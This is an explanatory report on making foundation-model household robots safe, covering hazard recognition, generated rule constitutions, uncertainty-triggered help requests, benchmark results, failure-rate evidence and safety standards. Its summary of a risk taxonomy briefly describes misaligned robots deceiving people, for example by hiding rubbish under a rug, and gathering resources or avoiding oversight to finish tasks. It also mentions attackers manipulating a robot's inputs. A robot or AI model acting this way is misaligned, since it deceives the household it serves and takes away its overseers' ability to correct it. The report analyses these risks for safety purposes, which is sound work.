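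But people can comfortably stay away from a pool for most of the day, while a gate across the kitchen would keep delaying them or interrupting the robot. A robot that cleans the whole house would also need a barrier around every room it entered. For water that families can't fence off, such as a farm dam, Royal Life Saving WA's *Why restrict children's access to water?* suggests putting the barrier around the child, in a safe play area. A playpen would work for a toddler while the robot drained the pasta, but it wouldn't work for a ten-year-old, or for a toddler if the robot worked all day.

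### Cost and consent

Laws can make families pay for barriers. Western Australia requires fences around home pools and heavily penalises owners who don't comply. One rule works for every house because pools are dangerous in much the same way everywhere, but a rule for home robots would have to allow for open-plan kitchens, shared flats and homes with no room for a robot cupboard.

The cost of room sensors depends more on the home than on the robot, because every room needs its own sensors and a family that moves house has to install them again. Tags are probably cheaper to install, but someone has to charge them, replace lost ones and buy spares for visitors. Sensors and tags are both an expense on top of the robot's price, and families will be tempted to skip them if the robot works without them.

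Getting people's consent may be harder than paying for the equipment. An employer can keep workers without vests off the robot floor, but a family is unlikely to turn away a friend who doesn't want to wear a tag. Tags that show where people are could also let one member of a household track another. Cameras raise similar problems, since guests, cleaners and carers may not have agreed to them. Fleming and Brayne describe how cameras in some American care homes raised ethical questions about balancing privacy and dignity against safety. People are least likely to want sensors in bathrooms and bedrooms, even though sensors there would protect them from the robot.

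## How does a foundation-model robot recognise and avoid danger?

Gates, tags and forbidden zones limit where a robot and the people around it can go. They don't help when the robot is beside a high chair, where it is supposed to be, and hands a one-year-old a whole blueberry. The child could choke. To prevent that, the robot has to recognise the berry and the child, and infer that a child that age will probably put the berry in their mouth.

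### From blueberries to bleach

Suppose a parent says, "Give Mia some blueberries, then clean the kitchen." Some robots divide such a request between two models. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes a planner that breaks the request into steps and checks whether each one has worked. A vision-language-action model then carries out the steps. Song, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, write the two stages as functions:

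plan = f_plan(o, l)

action = f_act(o, l | plan)

Here o is what the robot observes and l is the instruction. The vertical bar means that the second model also takes the plan into account, if there is one.

The robot first detects what is in the room. Its cameras show a small child, a bowl of berries, a knife and two bottles under the sink. A model trained on broad data can distinguish a baby from a cat and read the word "ammonia" on a label, whereas a light curtain detects only that something has broken a beam.

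The robot then has to infer what could cause harm. The berries are dangerous because of who will eat them, and the bottles because one contains bleach and the other ammonia, so a force limit would not prevent either accident. As Sinha and colleagues note, someone who asks for a clean kitchen expects the robot not to mix bleach and ammonia, but doesn't say so.

Next, a learned planner may help the robot find a safer way to do the same chore. The robot could cut the berries at the far end of the counter, put the knife away and only then go to the high chair. Later it could clean with one product instead of two. A fence around the high chair would also prevent choking, but it would stop the robot from giving Mia her snack.

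Finally, the action model turns each step into movement. In one of DeepMind's examples, the planner checks the weather forecast for a trip to London and instructs the action model to pack a rain jacket. The action model breaks this into pieces lasting a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket, and then into motions such as moving the gripper left. Training can also teach it to hold a berry more gently than a knife handle. A force limit can't do this because it only sets a maximum, and the force allowed on a person's hand would crush a berry.

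### Three groups of risks

Sinha and colleagues divide the risks of generalist robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

Contextual hazards depend on the situation as well as on the robot's position and speed. They range from physical ones, such as a collision, to semantic ones, such as serving peanuts to someone allergic to them. Sinha and colleagues see no sharp line between the two, and consider a hazard more semantic the more it depends on context and the longer the harm takes to appear.

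Misalignment means that the robot acts against people's values or wishes even though the user meant no harm. The fault can lie in its reasoning, its movements or a mismatch between the two. For example, a robot may plan correctly to pick up a bag of crisps and then crush them with its grip. Sinha and colleagues also include movements that frighten people because they are unpredictable, offensive gestures, and deception, such as sweeping rubbish under the rug. In the most extreme cases, a robot gathers resources or avoids oversight because this helps it finish its tasks. That is a longer-term concern, and a family buying a robot today has more reason to worry about handling mistakes like crushing the crisps.

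Adversarial actors are people who misuse a robot or attack its software, for instance to spy on a household through its cameras. They can also make the robot act unsafely by manipulating its inputs.

### Giving the robot written rules

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obeyed three laws, the first of which forbade harming people. Roboticists said in 2009 that they couldn't program such laws because the laws were in English. Developers can now put English rules directly into a foundation model's prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of rules a constitution.

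Writing a rule for every household danger by hand would take forever, so they generated the rules from pictures and hospital injury reports. For the pictures, the process works like this:

1. It starts with an ordinary photograph from a robot or a person doing everyday tasks.
2. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, proposes a change that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child beside the robot. An image generator makes the change.
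3. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new picture. For each one it writes good, neutral and bad instructions, along with rules that would forbid the bad ones.
4. The researchers assemble the rules into constitutions of different lengths.

The contexts are needed because the same action can be right in one job and dangerous in another. Picking up a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

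Before the robot acts, a model receives the constitution, the current image and the proposed instruction, and judges whether the instruction breaks any of the constitution's rules. In one test, the instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classed this as a violation, cited a rule about fire hazards and suggested turning off the stove first.

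Generated rules are often too blunt, so Sermanet and colleagues also automated amending them. One technique changes the details of a case to make the safe answer less obvious. For example, a question about mowing a steep, slippery slope becomes harder if the mower has good traction and a frame that protects the driver in a rollover. Amending one constitution raised its agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 per cent, higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution.

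The model still disagreed with people in about one case in six. Many of these disagreements may be harmless, because people were judging whether an instruction was desirable, which depends on preferences as well as the risk of injury.

Rules in plain language suit homes because a family can read them and add its own, such as a ban on peanuts. Sermanet and colleagues oppose a single constitution for every robot, since laws and customs differ. They also found a trade-off in length, with a very short constitution leaving more to the model's judgement and a long, detailed one holding up better if something has compromised the model. However well a rule about unattended stoves is written, a robot can't follow it if the model doesn't notice that the stove is on.

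### Reasoning first and penalising mistakes

Developers can also have a model write out intermediate steps before it answers or moves, which they call thinking. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this improves safety. Models received a picture and a limit on what the robot could handle, such as a maximum weight, and had to point only to objects within the limit. Thinking reduced violations, and smaller models gained the most. However, OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent improvement between medium and high thinking effort.

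Thinking alone isn't enough to avoid danger, as one answer shows. The model had to point to things the robot could touch in a picture of a climbing rope, part of which was glowing from friction. The robot's rule was not to touch anything hot from friction. The model identified the glowing section and wrote that it must avoid touching it, but then pointed to it because it had misread the request as one for the forbidden objects.

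Jindal and colleagues then trained a model to reason in a fixed order. They made 200 examples in which the reasoning lists every object in the picture, marks each as allowed or forbidden, and gives points only for the allowed ones. The model first learned to imitate these examples. It then practised by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In simplified form, the score was:

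R = R_task − λV

R_task rewards pointing correctly. V is 1 if any point lands on a forbidden object and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is too small, the model can still score well while breaking rules. If it is too large, the safest strategy may be to point at nothing, and a robot trained that way would not do chores.

The trained model broke the rules less often than any of the major models in the comparison, and its reasoning was half as long. Its pointing accuracy didn't change significantly, so it hadn't become safer by not attempting the task. After training, it handled the rope correctly. But a point on a picture only specifies a target, and the training didn't penalise an arm for brushing against the rope on its way to something else.

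Penalising real movements is harder because the robot has to make dangerous movements to learn from them. Sinha and colleagues suggest practising in world models, which generate what the robot would see after each action, but these models are poor at predicting events unlike those in their training data. Another option is to show the robot how to recover from failures. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called FailSafe that generates varied failures and pairs each with a corrective action. Training on these pairs improved several vision-language-action models. A robot that has learned to recover from a slipping cup may do better with a slipping jar, but it can still be unable to recover from a kind of failure that FailSafe never generated.

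### Asking for help

A robot can stop and ask when it is unsure, but this requires a way to measure uncertainty. A model's own confidence is a poor measure if the model is often confidently wrong. Running several copies of a model and checking whether they agree is a standard technique, but it takes too much computing power with large models. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend methods such as conformal prediction, which uses a model's past mistakes to adjust its confidence and works without access to the model's internals.

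Suppose the planner lists possible actions and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The method has two stages:

1. **Calibration.** Developers collect n requests for which they know the right action. For each request they calculate s = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right action), so a high s means that the model did badly. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, becomes the threshold q.
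2. **Use.** For a new request, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 calibration requests and an error rate of 10 per cent, q is the 90th-lowest score. If q is 0.75, the robot keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.25. A parent tells it to wipe the high chair "with the spray", and there are three sprays on the shelf. The model gives the vinegar spray 0.55, the bleach spray 0.30 and the oven cleaner 0.10. The vinegar and bleach sprays both remain, so the robot asks which to use. If the vinegar spray had scored 0.85 and the others less than 0.25, the robot would have started wiping without asking.

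The method guarantees that, on average, the actions the robot keeps will include the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. When they don't, and only one wrong action is left, the robot carries it out without asking. The guarantee holds only if new requests come from the same mix as the calibration requests, and those of a family with unusual cupboards and habits may not. Developers can choose a lower error rate, but then the robot asks more questions, and a parent who gets ten while cooking dinner will probably start saying yes to all of them. Sinha and colleagues warn that too many requests for help would overwhelm people and defeat the purpose of the robot.

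### Scores on questions, pictures and videos

Most evidence on semantic safety comes from tests in which no robot moves. Sermanet and colleagues created the first set of questions, ASIMOV, and Jindal and colleagues built a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, using reports from about 100 American emergency departments. A model turned the reports into written scenarios and short videos, such as one in which a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. A third part consists of pictures with limits on what the robot can handle. Five people judged each written scenario and video, and the researchers dropped cases where the judges disagreed too much.

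They tested the leading models of September 2025. The first two results below are averages for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe | The same scenarios | 88.7% correct |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | The same scenarios | 74% correct for the top models |
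| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | The same scenarios | 66% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | 287 videos | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Point only to objects the robot may handle | 164 pictures | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were better at recognising a danger than at judging how an action would affect it, but the second skill matters more for a robot. They also did worse with videos than with text. The gap was 40 per cent for GPT-5, 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This gap matters because a home robot has to rely on its cameras rather than on written descriptions of its surroundings.

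DeepMind's planner for *Gemini Robotics 1.5* was better than its predecessor at recognising risks, judging actions and timing interventions. Newer models have improved a great deal on related tests. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a new planner in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an article for a company that sells customer-service AI, gives the figures from DeepMind's charts. The new planner scored 97.9 per cent for following safety instructions, compared with 47.2 per cent for the version released a few months earlier, and 95.9 and 91.4 per cent for two general-purpose models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At detecting people within a metre, it scored 93.0 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent for Opus 5 and 83.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

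Models are improving so fast that the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what they can do now. Safety also depends heavily on the planner's version. A robot with the previous planner would have broken safety instructions about half the time in this test. A score of 93.0 per cent still means an error in one case out of 14. If a robot made such a judgement every time someone walked past, a busy family would see several errors a day.

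Other tests from 2026 deal more directly with chores:

- *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) measures whether models can spot a robot's unsafe action while it is happening. It has 438 cases, made with physical simulation and video generation, across six areas of the home. Slow perception and gaps in common sense are among the weaknesses that it targets.
- *SPOC* (2026) has models plan household tasks one step at a time when they can see only part of the scene. The hazards include fire, spilled liquids, injury and pollution. Leading models had particular trouble with limits that nobody had stated, and the ban on mixing bleach with ammonia is usually one of those.
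- ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced along with the new planner, tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts that a task is impossible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

### Tests on physical robots

A robot that answers every safety question correctly can still make physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass. DeepMind tested the 2025 planner and action model together on eight long tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot. In one task, the robot had to search the web to find out which foods were suitable for someone with a nut allergy. The failure rate was 22 per cent, made up of 9 per cent for wrong plans, 9 per cent for movements that didn't complete the step, and 4 per cent for ending a step too early or too late. With a general-purpose model as the planner, the failure rate was 44.5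 per cent, mostly because the plans were worse.

For the 2026 action model, Utomo lists these success rates:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Pick something up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Humanoid | Pick something up from a table | 68.4% |
| Humanoid | Pick something up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
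| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Tie a bin bag | 44% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two-armed robot with simple grippers | Pick up and place various objects | 74.2% |

These rates measure usefulness more than safety. A robot can fail to pick up a sock without harming anyone, or successfully light the stove but set fire to a tea towel. Still, a robot that fails in more than half its attempts to pick things up from the floor shouldn't carry hot soup, even if it scores 97.9 per cent for following safety instructions.

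The table doesn't include the number of attempts. All the scores for the five-fingered hands are multiples of 4 per cent, which would fit 25 attempts per task. If so, the true success rate for screwing in a bulb could be from about 20 to 55 per cent.

The scores also do not measure how well a robot would do in a home it had never seen. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* includes tests of new tasks in new surroundings, but DeepMind compared its models on robots in work cells, and during development it ran more than 90 per cent of the trials in simulation. Of the five developers that Utomo compared in August 2026, only DeepMind gave absolute success rates for individual tasks. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported results relative to a baseline, while Figure, Tesla and Unitree gave no success rates.

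Results may be worse in unfamiliar homes because, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, current models still tend to memorise their training scenes instead of learning skills that carry over to new ones. A robot that opens the drawers in its developer's kitchen perfectly might pull a family's cutlery drawer onto the floor if that drawer has no stop. A convincing test would need many attempts in many homes, since 100 attempts in one kitchen all involve the same drawers.

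### Unfamiliar objects and blocked views

A robot may misjudge what an unfamiliar object is for or how to hold it. Song and colleagues report that predictions about how to handle an object become unreliable when the object is new, the scene is cluttered or the task is long. Models can also identify objects that aren't there. In one of DeepMind's automated tests, the model had to point to a bag of salt and vinegar crisps in a picture that contained only a similar bag of jalapeño crisps, and it pointed to the jalapeño bag. If a robot made the same mistake when fetching medicine, it could poison someone.

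Homes are also full of things that block a robot's view. A child behind the kitchen island doesn't appear in the camera image, so the robot has to allow for someone being there. Microsoft's *AsgardBench*, a test of household planning in simulation, found that models miss small details in cluttered scenes, lose track of how far a task has progressed and often fail to update their plans after seeing something new.

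Some hazards can't be seen even from the right angle. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, someone has loosened the lid of a jar, and the robot has to remember this so that it doesn't pick the jar up by the lid. Other hazards require different senses. A robot that can't smell could serve spoiled milk, and it wouldn't notice gas from a burner that had failed to light. Better reasoning won't help if the robot never gets the necessary information, but an alarm in the kitchen would help with the gas.

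### When the plan is right and the movement is wrong

A robot may recognise a danger, describe it correctly and still cause it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* cites the AgentSafe tests, in which models detected hazards but didn't produce safe plans over a long series of actions. In the blueberry example, the robot might identify Mia as too young for whole berries and cut the first few, then drop the rest into her bowl uncut ten steps later.

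The error can also arise between the planner and the action model. The planner may give a safe instruction, such as "put the knife at the back of the counter", and the arm may still leave the knife near the edge. Scores for the new DeepMind planner roughly indicate how much performance is lost at this stage. According to Utomo, it scored 74 per cent when a person carried out its instructions by remote control and 60 per cent when the action model did. The person could presumably make up for vague instructions and bad grasps. Sinha and colleagues add that two models that each work well can still produce dangerous behaviour together, for instance because one reacts to a scene that the other has already changed.

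This weakens one of the main arguments for thinking before acting. DeepMind says the robot is safer because people can read its reasoning and predict its next step. That works as long as the movements follow from the reasoning. If they don't, a parent who reads a sensible plan on a screen may stop watching just before the arm does something else. Reading the plan can catch errors in it, but the robot also needs a check on its movements, such as a safety filter.

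### Noticing a person in time

Large models are slow, and danger in a kitchen can develop within a second. The new DeepMind planner can identify key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for watering plants, but pouring hot coffee for a second too long could overfill the cup. Smaller models respond faster, but in the 2025 tests they were generally worse at recognising danger. GPT-5 mini, for example, was 20 per cent less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury.

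Hansen and Xu report that the new planner stops a humanoid when someone comes near and lets it continue once the area is clear. This resembles the monitored stop in a factory cell, with a learned model in place of the laser scanner. But Utomo notes that the streaming version of the planner accepts only one image per second. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second could be outside the one-metre zone in one image and touching the robot by the next. A robot could use faster sensors to detect people and leave slower decisions, such as whether to cut the berries, to the planner.

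Google DeepMind doesn't present these models as a replacement for such sensors. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the 2025 models, says their ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the 2026 planner, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. That seems to include a kitchen with a toddler and a pot of boiling pasta.

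## What would prove that learned perception is reliable enough?

Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its planner for safety. A company that wanted its robot's learned perception to count as protection would have to show that the perception very rarely fails. Machinery engineers already grade protective devices by how often they fail, but their method suits switches and control computers better than software that recognises people.

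### What a performance level measures

A performance level grades a safety function from a to e by how rarely it may fail dangerously. A gate switch fails dangerously if it sticks and the robot keeps moving after someone opens the gate. A switch that stops the robot for no reason has failed safely. Level d, which ISO 10218 requires for all but the smallest and slowest industrial robots, allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours. Level e is about ten times stricter.

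Engineers calculate a switch's failure rate from test data on its parts rather than waiting a million hours to see whether it fails. Suppose a tenth of gate switches of one type fail dangerously within 2 million operations. The usual method then assumes one dangerous failure per 20 million operations. If a family opens the kitchen gate 20 times a day, that is one dangerous failure in about 2,740 years. No switch lasts that long, but among 2,740 such switches in normal use, about one a year would fail dangerously.

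According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the grade also depends on whether a second channel can still stop the machine if the first breaks, what share of dangerous faults the system detects by itself, and how well the two channels resist a single cause that could break both. In a Siemens emergency-stop system that the paper uses as a reference, the parts that detect the button press and process the signal have a combined rate of about one dangerous failure in 170 million hours.

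All these figures describe parts that break. A robot's camera, computer and model can all be working as designed when the model mistakes a crawling child for a pile of laundry. No component has failed, so the calculated failure rate doesn't include the mistake.

A second channel may not help either. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, point out that AI perception is inherently probabilistic, while industrial standards require deterministic behaviour. Their prototype runs two low-cost computers in parallel as a step towards level d. If one computer breaks, the other can still stop the robot. But if both ran the same model on similar images, they could make the same mistake about the child.

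*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a paper by Siemens engineers, bases its safety claim on a light curtain and an emergency stop outside the robot, not on the robot's own perception. The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, has a laser sensor that stops it in front of obstacles, but nobody has established a performance level for that stop.

Even with perfect detection, a humanoid's stop would have no performance level. An ordinary machine stops when heavy-duty switches called contactors cut its power, and engineers know how often contactors fail. A humanoid could fall if its power were cut, so it relies on software to stay balanced as it stops, and nobody has a failure rate for that software.

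Engineers also need a precise description of a safety function before they can grade it. The Siemens cell has a simple one. If someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, the robot must come to a balanced standstill and stay there until a person resets it. "Stop when anyone comes within a metre" could be a safety function too. "Don't give a one-year-old anything they could choke on" is much harder to specify, because nobody can list every such object. A performance level could therefore cover detecting people, but is unlikely to cover the rest of the robot's judgement.

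### Counting hours without a failure

Since engineers can't calculate a model's failure rate from its parts, a company could try to measure it by running many robots and counting the failures. Suppose dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is:

P = e^(−λT)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the company has to run the robots for about 3 million hours with a clean record. If the rate were exactly one per million hours, the robots would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record over that time (λ = 0.000001, P = 0.05). The table shows how long 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would take.

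| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 38 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours (upper limit of level d) | 3 million | 375 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours (lower limit of level d) | 30 million | About 10 years |

One failure during the test would raise the number of test hours required for the upper limit of level d from 3 million to about 4.7 million, which would take 593 days.

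A company with 10,000 robots could collect 3 million hours in 38 days. It would still need test homes that resemble its customers' homes. If 30 of 1,000 test homes had a crawling baby, only 90,000 of the 3 million hours would be in homes with one. If no failures occurred in those hours, that would show only that the failure rate in such homes was below about 33 per million hours.

The company also has to notice the failures. A robot that doesn't detect a child has no record of missing one, and if no one is hurt, the family may not notice either. Someone would have to check the recordings or compare them with data from another sensor, which means filming families at home for months.

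### What an update does to the evidence

The clean record is evidence only for the software version that produced it. If the company retrains the model, the new version may detect people better, or it may no longer recognise someone lying on the floor. With monthly updates, 1,000 robots would collect 240,000 hours on each version, enough to rule out a failure rate of 12.5 per million hours, which is more than ten times the upper limit of level d. The company would need 12,500 robots to collect 3 million hours in a month.

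An update may not invalidate the existing evidence. If a separate program detects people, the company can leave that program unchanged while improving how the robot folds towels. A vision-language-action model has no such separate part, so training it on towels could also change how the robot responds to a child.

Certified safety software is slow and expensive to update. Veo Robotics, which developed 3D sensing to protect people around industrial robots, had to go through a review with the certification company TÜV Rheinland whenever it changed its software. According to Robotics 24/7's *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards*, its engineers wrote the safety code from scratch so that they could understand all the ways it could fail, which took a very competent team two extra years. Developers of foundation-model robots release new versions within months,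 and nobody can trace every way a large learned model might fail.

### A thousand misses a day

Counting encounters with people measures perception more directly than counting hours, because a robot alone in a laundry room has no one to detect. Suppose people come near a robot ten times a day, and it fails to notice them in time in one encounter out of 10,000. Across a million homes, there would be 10 million encounters and 1,000 misses a day.

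If encounters were independent, a company could check this miss rate in a month by observing about 30,000 encounters without a miss across 100 homes. But encounters often aren't independent, because a robot that misses a child in dark pyjamas on Monday may miss the same child all week.

But one miss in 10,000 encounters is far too many for level d. With ten encounters in an eight-hour day, the robot would miss 125 people per million hours. To get that down to one, it could miss only one person in 1.25 million encounters.

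Level d looks less strict when a million homes each have a robot. A factory robot that runs 8,000 hours a year, at the highest rate of dangerous failures level d allows, would fail dangerously about once in 125 years. A million home robots with the same failure rate, each running eight hours a day, would together have eight dangerous failures a day.

Most misses would not injure anyone. The robot may be moving away from the person, the person may step aside, or the contact may be too gentle to hurt. A rough estimate multiplies these chances:

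injuries = misses × chance that the robot is heading for the person × chance that the person doesn't get out of the way × chance that the contact injures them

If the three chances were 1 in 10, 1 in 5 and 1 in 20, the 1,000 misses would lead to one injury a day, or 365 a year. These chances are invented, and they would differ greatly between households. If nobody could get out of the way, as with babies, there would be five injuries a day. If people moved away as usual but the robots were carrying boiling water, so that every contact caused a burn, there would be 20 a day.

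Developers can make the detector miss fewer people by having it stop the robot for anything that faintly resembles a person. The robot will then stop for dolls and coats on hooks too, which gives owners a reason to switch the detector off.

### Simulation, extra sensors and staged release

In simulation, developers can place a crawling child in thousands of kitchens without endangering anyone, and repeat the test after every update. But the results only show how well the detector recognises simulated children. Before relying on them for real children, developers have to recreate real scenes in the simulator and check that the robot makes the same mistakes there as in the real ones. The simulator will also lack situations that nobody thought of, and the training data may well lack them too.

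Real homes have to supply those cases. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that robots need to learn from every unexpected failure, as driverless cars do. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind car companies in building the systems to collect and use such data. iMerit has a commercial interest in saying so, but driverless cars show how much evidence a company may need. According to Cass, their developers spent billions of dollars and more than ten years on it.

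A second sensor can catch people the first one misses. Suppose a heat sensor backs up the camera and misses one person in 1,000. If the two sensors' misses were independent, only about one of the camera's 1,000 daily misses would remain. But a blanket can hide a child from both sensors. If situations like that caused 10 per cent of the camera's misses, about 101 a day would remain. The Siemens engineers use 10 per cent as a cautious estimate of how often a fault in a control system affects both channels. A robot company would have to measure the overlap for its own sensors, which requires many examples of rare misses.

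Safety-rated scanners and cameras avoid much of the recognition problem, because they only have to detect that something is in a certain space. Manufacturers can test and certify a sensor for such a narrow task. But these sensors don't distinguish a child from a chair, and a home robot has to work close to chairs all day. If the robot's software selected which objects the sensors should ignore, safety would depend on learned recognition again.

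A company can also release robots in stages and permit only the tasks that the evidence supports. If 100 robots worked eight hours a day for 90 days without a dangerous failure, that would rule out a rate above about 42 dangerous failures per million hours. That limit may be good enough for a light, slow robot that folds laundry, because a miss would rarely hurt anyone, but not for a robot that carries boiling water past a toddler. The first families would take a larger risk than later ones, and visitors and children in those homes would share it without agreeing to it.

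### Guidance on AI in safety functions

Standards bodies are working out how to judge learned software in a safety function. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers three ways to combine AI with functional safety. Developers can use AI inside a safety function, such as a learned detector that stops the robot when a person comes near. They can put a conventional safety function around a machine that AI controls, such as a fixed speed limit on an arm that a learned model steers. Or they can use AI to help design the safety function.

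The conventional safety function is easiest to certify because nobody has to prove anything about the learned model. But it protects people only from dangers it can measure, which leaves out most semantic hazards.

TR 5469 describes methods and risks but doesn't set requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is planned in three parts: requirements, guidance, and examples of application. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a new project in May 2024, and the comment period for a draft of the examples part closed in April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a company and its certifier have to agree on how much evidence is enough for a learned detector.

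### ISO 13482 and Lee's criticism

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for home robots. The 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* notes that ISO did not design the standard for two-legged robots or for AI that makes its own decisions.

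The revision extends the standard to service robots in personal and commercial use. It bases its safety requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on functional safety. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and it was still awaiting approval in June 2026. By August, the certification company Intertek was advertising a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026". The advertisement doesn't establish that ISO has published the new edition.

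Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the draft leaves out the hardest part. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Lee argues that safety depends on how people and robots affect each other. If a robot moves towards an older woman to help her, she may step back and lose her balance even if the robot never touches her. Guidance related to the standard mentions hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions by the robot, but Lee says it has no means of enforcement and sets no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from how people and robots react to each other.

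Lee also asks whose behaviour the standard should treat as normal. A detector that works for healthy adults may do worse with someone who shuffles or uses a walking frame. Older people are often the intended users of care robots, but Lee says the groups drafting the standard don't systematically include them. Restricting the robot to tidy rooms and healthy adults would make the problem easier but the robot much less useful.

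The interview includes no reply from the ISO committee. Expecting the committee to enforce a standard is asking a lot, since ISO cannot punish manufacturers and governments decide whether to make a standard binding. The complaint about test methods is stronger, because a standard can include concrete tests for a home machine, as the European mower standards do with an artificial child's foot. A standard for home robots would need a much larger range of bodies, postures and movements, and somebody would have to choose them.

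### Standards for humanoids

A home humanoid may not fit either of two standards. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for dynamically stable robots, but the committee draft, still under review in June 2026, covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It refers makers of household robots back to ISO 13482.

Another ISO project, ISO 25874, may eventually set common safety requirements for industrial and service robots. It was a working draft in April 2026, and it recognises that people of any age or ability may use a service robot.

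The engineering association IEEE set up a study group to find out what humanoids need beyond existing standards. More than 60 people took part, according to The Robot Report. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the group's recommendations, which are not themselves a standard. The group wants a shared way to classify humanoids, measurable tests of stability, and guidance on how humanoids should interact with people. It considers stability the biggest obstacle. The average humanoid in its survey weighs 66 kilograms, and the group warns that a collapsing robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an older person.

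The group proposes that ASTM, another standards organisation, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety limits. A test of whether a robot stays upright when a child pulls its arm would need a repeatable method of pulling, a measure of how far the robot sways, and a safety limit on that sway.

China has moved faster. In February 2026 its industry ministry released HEIS 2026, a system of standards for humanoids and other robots with embodied AI. According to Robot Today, the standards cover six areas, including vision-language-action models, the data used to train them, complete machines, safety and household service, and grade robots' intelligence from level 1 to level 5.

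ISO 10218 assesses each use of a robot, whereas a Chinese intelligence grade stays with the robot wherever it works. Such a grade suits home robots in one respect, because no integrator visits each home to assess the robot there. But it differs from a performance level, which measures how reliably a safety function works. A robot could earn a high grade for completing difficult chores and still fail to detect a crawling child too often. A family would need to know how often it fails and in what conditions, such as dim light or a cluttered floor.

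### European law from January 2027

Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets binding safety requirements and applies from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and similar rules for machines with such systems built in.

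The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists these products among six categories that need an outside assessment. Manufacturers of some other risky machines may assess their own products if they fully apply suitable European standards, according to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026). This difference gives companies a reason to use a conventional sensor with a fixed rule for safety functions instead of a learned model.

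The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it isn't clear which learned models count. A model that keeps learning in someone's home seems to fit. Most models stop learning before sale and stay fixed until the next update. Intertek (2025) argues that the rules cover these too, since their behaviour comes from training and can be hard to predict. Intertek sells certification services, so it would benefit from a broad definition. A narrow definition would let a company avoid compulsory outside assessment by fixing its model before sale, even though a fixed model can fail to detect a child just as easily.

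The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Machinery Expert Group approved four chapters in November 2026. The editors had not yet agreed on how to explain AI safety functions, according to their October report.

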